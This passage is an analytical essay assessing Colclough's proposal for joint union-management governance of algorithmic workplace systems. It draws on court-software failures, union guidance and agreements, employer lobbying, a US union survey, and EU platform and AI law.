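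One compromise would let management overrule the Governance Body if management gave written reasons in the log. Management would then deserve the liability, because it would always have the last word. The body's power would be reduced to delay and publicity, which is closer to strong consultation than to approval. If a union insisted on a real veto, the employer would probably ask not to be liable for harms that follow from a refusal.

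### From the complaints to the remedy

Colclough acknowledges that governance across a system's design and use "was not directly mentioned by the interviewees", and neither was data protection. The interviewees described what had gone wrong and suggested some organisational and political solutions, and she inferred that joint oversight was the solution they were missing. She explains the omission by saying that "we don't know what we don't know", and people can indeed describe a problem accurately without knowing how to solve it. The interviews are therefore evidence of bad rollouts, but not of demand for a Governance Body, let alone of its success.

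An ordinary management team could also address these complaints without co-governance. The National Audit Office found that HMCTS had chosen the riskiest design without fully appraising the alternatives, tested the system poorly and begun the national rollout after a limited evaluation at one court, in Derby. It recommended better support for users and a published, prioritised list of improvements.

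The Common Platform also gives reason to doubt that board seats are enough. The CPS was jointly in charge of the project, yet the project team did not clearly understand what the CPS needed. The police had a member on the programme board and an officer seconded to the team, but the National Police Chiefs' Council felt that the system did not meet police requirements. Unions might have done better, since their members used the software all day, but they would have had the same difficulty influencing the project from a board seat.

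The failed notifications are the strongest evidence in Colclough's favour. Between June 2021 and August 2022, 3,011 notifications did not reach other agencies, and 35 people were left without the electronic tags they should have had. HMCTS's error reports showed nothing wrong, because they covered the Common Platform but not the email system beyond it. Goodwin told the Public Accounts Committee that he believed a "sharp-eyed" court clerk in Wales had spotted the problem by checking whether a notification had arrived. An ex-post evaluation with staff would make such checks routine, though the clerk made this one without an evaluation.

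HMCTS also had a warning from its interim evaluation in Derby in December 2020, which recorded concerns that notifications might not always reach other agencies. Two months later it decided to go ahead nationally. The auditors do not say whether the cause was the same. A joint body might have insisted on an answer to these concerns before the rollout, but Colclough's Advisory Board could only have advised delay, and her Governance Body would have had no explicit power over it.

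Colclough has no comparison with workplaces where managers and unions oversaw a system together, so she cannot show that joint oversight would have reduced faults or stress. HMCTS could have made such a comparison when it introduced the Common Platform to the courts in stages over three years, by setting up joint evaluations in some courts and comparing their errors, working hours and sickness absence with those in the rest.

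## How unions and employers have responded

A union can call its policy "co-governance" without putting Colclough's questions to an employer, so its guidance documents are good evidence of the language it has adopted but weaker evidence that its stewards use the guidance. Even asking all the questions may not make members better off, so finding out whether workers benefit requires measuring outcomes such as hours, stress or pay.

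### PSI's training programme

Colclough has reached unions mainly through Public Services International (PSI). In a three-year project called Our Digital Future, PSI and the Why Not Lab trained union leaders, bargaining officials and legal experts from public service unions around the world. The project also set up regional hubs of "digital rights organisers", union members who have taken the full course and pass it on to local unions. Colclough and Lappin described the project in the Stanford Social Innovation Review shortly after finishing it. PSI's web page *Winning a digital world that works for workers* collects the project's materials, including a guide to running the workshops.

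PSI also built the Digital Bargaining Hub, a database of clauses from real agreements, along with union guidance and framework agreements. Negotiators can adapt the clauses to their own workplace. This should help stewards turn their questions into clauses, since they can show a reluctant manager that another employer has already signed something similar. PSI also promotes a "digital right of entry" clause, which extends a union's right to enter a workplace into a right to know what technology the employer uses there, and how.

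The model's weak point is probably the unions' capacity. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that algorithmic management is a new and challenging topic and that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to deal with it. Jarc was not talking about Colclough's model, but the remark applies to it because the model requires a lot from stewards who already have other duties. PSI seems to see the problem too, since it offers unions a separate tool to assess their digital readiness.

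PSI's page lists the question guide but does not name a union that has used it with an employer. The clearest named adopters are the three Norwegian unions that wrote their own version with Colclough, but this does not show that they have used it with employers. PSI could learn a good deal by asking its organisers, a year after the course, how many had met management, how many got answers, and how many of the answers led to a clause.

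### "Co-governance" in British guidance

The TUC adopted the term "co-governance" a year before it published Colclough's report. *People-Powered Technology*, its August 2022 guidance for union representatives, uses the term to mean that workers "influence and oversee the use of technology alongside their employer" through consultation and collective bargaining. This is looser than Colclough's usage, because an employer who consulted the union and then ignored it could claim to fit the definition, even though the two had not overseen the technology jointly.

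The TUC's detailed advice is more demanding. The TUC wants a technology committee to act as gatekeeper for proposed systems. It says the committee could accept a system, ask for more information, insist on a trial, postpone adoption until someone has assessed the impact, change how the system weighs its variables, or reject it.

In this guidance, the TUC thanks Colclough, cites her 2021 guide for its questions on procurement, and credits her for the People Plan and for questions about the data lifecycle. The word "co-governance" may well have come from her too, since it is in the title of that guide, but the TUC does not give a source for it. The TUC took its steps for joint oversight of a project from a presentation by Ruben Ranz of the Spanish union UGT. Its model for committees is an agreement drafted by the British union Unite. That agreement includes specialist representatives who get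 paid time for the work and a technology fund that the employer pays for.

The Welsh Government published *Managing technology that manages people*, guidance for public bodies in Wales, on behalf of the Workforce Partnership Council, where the government, public employers and unions meet. The council was due to consider it for agreement in November 2024. Under the guidance, employers and unions should start by auditing the systems already in use and keep a register that all staff can read. For a new system, they should prepare data protection, equality and algorithmic impact assessments. They should go ahead only if both sides consider the remaining risks acceptable, which comes close to giving unions a veto.

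The council's document uses the word "co-governance" in the part about what happens after adoption. Under its terms, workplace representatives should have periodic access to the system and be able to examine decisions made with it. The two sides should look for unforeseen effects and check whether their agreed safeguards work, and the employer must be open to pausing or stopping the system. This closely resembles Colclough's ex-ante and ex-post evaluations. But the document does not mention Colclough, and the council thanks Philippa Collins, a law lecturer at the University of Bristol, for her contribution. People working on the same problem often arrive at similar answers, so the resemblance does not establish that Colclough influenced the document.

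The Welsh guidance should carry more weight with employers than the TUC's, which is a union body's advice to unions. Public bodies in Wales have a legal duty to work in partnership with their unions, and unions can report those that don't. It is unclear whether the guidance has changed anything, and the council said only that it "may" evaluate how well public bodies implement it.

One example in the guidance closely resembles the home-care scheduler that Colclough and Johnston imagined. Home-care workers in Caerphilly carry hand-held devices that record their actual routes and times, which has made their schedules more accurate. Unions helped resolve staff concerns about intrusive monitoring. This is encouraging, but the guidance has no figures on the carers' hours, workload or stress, and the example is meant to illustrate what technology can offer.

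### What unions have won

Colclough and Lappin describe two union successes. In one, Las Vegas hotel housekeepers in the Culinary Union won contract language by mapping the routes their app gave them. Colclough and Lappin call this "participatory design", but the housekeepers did not help design the app, which they still use. They gathered evidence of harm and bargained over it, as unions have long done with machinery.

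The Australian case followed Robodebt, an automated system that the government used to wrongly order around half a million people to repay benefits. At least three people killed themselves over the stress, according to Colclough and Lappin. The Community and Public Sector Union, which represents the staff who run the welfare system, kept raising concerns and faced accusations of illegal strike action. A court eventually ruled Robodebt illegal, and the government had to return the money. The union has since negotiated clauses that let its members blow the whistle on unethical uses of algorithms.

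Colclough and Lappin believe the scandal "never would have happened" if the people affected had been able to understand and help govern the system. That is hard to accept because, by their own account, the union knew something was wrong and said so, but lacked the power to stop the system. A whistleblowing clause makes it safer for a worker to report a system like Robodebt, but someone with authority still has to act on the report. Colclough and Lappin do not say that either union used the question guide, so neither success shows that the guide works.

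Two British agreements that the TUC quotes look more like co-governance in practice. In one, from August 2021, the delivery firm Parcelforce agreed with the Communication Workers Union (CWU) to pilot technology that monitors how drivers behave on the road. The firm may not use any other function of the system unless the national parties agree. It must keep each driver's performance data confidential and may not use it to manage individual performance. It also agreed to train local union representatives to give them the same overview of the system as depot managers, and to involve the union in monitoring and adjusting the system "where agreed necessary".

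Royal Mail's December 2020 agreement with the CWU provides for joint trials of new technology before it is adopted, with success criteria set in advance and a limit of 90 days. The TUC does not connect either agreement with Colclough. It quotes the terms but gives no results, so its account does not show how often Parcelforce and the union have adjusted the system together.

### What employers say

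Most of the direct evidence on how employers react to Colclough's ideas comes from her own anecdotes and from PSI's advice to stewards. It suggests that managers are unprepared for questions about algorithmic systems, but it does not show whether they would agree to share control.

There is better evidence that managers are unprepared. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD working paper, reports on a survey of employers in which managers said that the tools often improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. But they also worried about unclear accountability, tools whose logic they could not easily follow, and inadequate protection of workers' health. The first two worries are much the same as Colclough's "managerial fuzz", and here the managers raised them. Managers with these worries might welcome a joint evaluation with workers, or they might only want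 better documentation.

Employer organisations have mostly argued about legislation rather than joint committees. In response to the European Commission's consultation on the Quality Jobs Act, BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, listed ten EU laws that already govern AI at work. It argued that further laws would delay the use of AI, raise costs and widen Europe's productivity gap with other regions. It would prefer a single tool that brings the existing requirements together, investment in skills, and lower compliance costs for small firms.

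BusinessEurope does not discuss joint control in the algorithmic management section of its response. Elsewhere, it supports agreements between employers and unions suited to a particular company or sector, but objects to "hard laws and quotas" on bargaining, arguing that they ignore the parties' autonomy and contractual freedom. It would presumably oppose a law that imposed Colclough's Governance Body on every employer, and have less reason to object if a firm agreed to one voluntarily.

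BusinessEurope's reasons for opposing legislation have shifted somewhat. In 2023 it cited the low uptake of algorithmic management in traditional workplaces (BusinessEurope, 2023). By 2026 it was arguing that algorithmic management is so firmly embedded in companies that new rules would disrupt it. Use may have grown in between, and the later argument includes older software that involves no AI. Still, the two arguments together seem to leave no right time to legislate.

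The German employers' confederation (BDA) favours collective agreements, which Colclough's model also relies on. BDA's *AI at work* (2026) argues that these agreements should take precedence over further EU law because they can fit the needs of a sector and its employees. But German employers bargain under laws that already give workers strong rights. As the TUC notes, German works councils have co-determination rights over software that draws conclusions about workers' behaviour and performance, and the employer must pay for an expert to help them assess AI. In a country without such rights, preferring agreements to law may leave workers with neither an agreement nor legal protection.

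On cost, BDA cites survey figures showing that 85 per cent of German companies called data protection the biggest obstacle to using AI and 81 per cent feared further legal restrictions. These figures measure firms' views of regulation, not the cost of a joint evaluation. Aloisi and De Stefano mention an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. This is the closest evidence here to a measured effect on workers, but it tested consultation rather than joint approval, and three firms in a country used to works councils are a small basis for generalising.

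Delay is a more serious objection, because a firm that must wait for a committee may fall behind competitors that don't. One answer is Royal Mail's 90-day limit, which works for a product that stays the same during the trial but less well for software that the vendor updates every few weeks.

The TUC also expects employers to raise confidentiality. They may say that somebody else owns the technology, or that a commercial contract forbids them to disclose how it works. The TUC suggests negotiating an agreement that workers' right to an explanation overrides intellectual property in certain circumstances. An employer would probably find it easier to let an expert examine the system under a duty of confidence and report to both sides. But a small firm that has already signed the vendor's contract may be unable to offer even that, so the union needs to raise the issue before the firm buys the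 system.

The remaining objection concerns the right to manage, an employer's authority to decide how to organise work. An employer can argue that it should have the last word because it bears the losses if a system fails. Colclough's liability clause strengthens this argument because it leaves management answerable for everything. The Parcelforce agreement mostly avoids this problem by limiting what the firm may do with the system while leaving managers to run the depots.

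Employers' lobbying has not persuaded the European Parliament. DIGITALEUROPE, on behalf of employers and business groups, asked members to reject the proposed legislation attached to a report on algorithmic management (*Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work*, 2025). Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wanted them to reject the whole report. The Parliament adopted its resolution in December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions (European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). The resolution recommends that the Commission propose a law, but does not itself bind employers.

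### A survey of American union members

The best numbers on what unions have put into contracts come from the United States. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) uses a YouGov survey of 1,634 union members from January and February 2025. YouGov asked whether their contract required the employer to do any of six things with electronic monitoring or automated tracking tools: notify workers before introducing the tools, explain how it would use the data, limit what it collected, give workers access to the data, let them correct it, and let them dispute decisions based on it.

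Some 38 per cent reported at least one of these provisions, and 42 per cent did not know. Notification was the most common, at 23 per cent, followed by an explanation of how the employer uses the data, at 18 per cent. Twelve per cent reported a right to correct data. Most members who reported any provision reported only one or two.

These are members' beliefs about their contracts, and nobody checked them against the contracts. They may be unreliable, because members with newer contracts were less likely to report a provision, though one would expect those contracts to cover such tools more. The share was 51 per cent among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier and 36 per cent among those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Perhaps some members were thinking of older clauses on cameras or time clocks, or guessed.

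Members who reported provisions were more likely to say they understood the tools and had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. The link held for provisions on notification, explanation, access and correction. Limits on data collection and the right to dispute decisions were not linked with input, which is a slight difficulty for Colclough, who wants both. But the right to dispute a decision may matter a great deal to the few workers who need it and little to the rest.

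Equitable Growth avoids calling any of this causal. A strong union might win both the clause and the influence, and members with more influence may also pay more attention to their contract. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a provision, which fits the first explanation. About a quarter of members said they understood the tools but had no say over them. Asking management questions can help members understand the tools, but these members evidently needed something more to gain a say.

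The survey does not test Colclough's model. Some of the six provisions overlap with the data rights she wants, but none involves managers and workers assessing a system together, keeping a log or approving changes. To test the model, a survey would need to include questions about joint evaluations and compare injuries, workloads or turnover in workplaces with and without them.

### What EU law adds

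The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It gives them the right to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

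This is close to Colclough's ex-post evaluation, and firmer than the GDPR's duty to seek workers' views "where appropriate". But two years is a long time for a courier with an unfair score, and the platform keeps the final decision. The directive also has to be incorporated into national law. Member states reached the deadline on 2 December 2026, and the Commission was still urging them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

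The AI Act applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms, but requires less of them. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, a category that includes many tools for recruiting and managing staff. This would answer the stewards' first question, about which systems the employer uses, but it gives them no part in evaluating the answer. Colclough would count a spreadsheet that ranks call handlers as an algorithmic system, but it probably falls outside the Act.

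The duty to inform workers is one of the obligations the EU delayed when it amended the Act in 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the obligations for this group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

In the meantime, unions could borrow a point that BDA makes against new legislation, which is that the EU's Framework Directive on health and safety already obliges employers to consult workers and their representatives when planning and introducing new technologies. This duty applies well beyond platforms and does not depend on whether the software counts as AI. It concerns effects on health and safety, and Colclough wants more than consultation. But a steward worried about the pace of work under a new scheduling system can invoke it now and ask Colclough's questions during the consultation.
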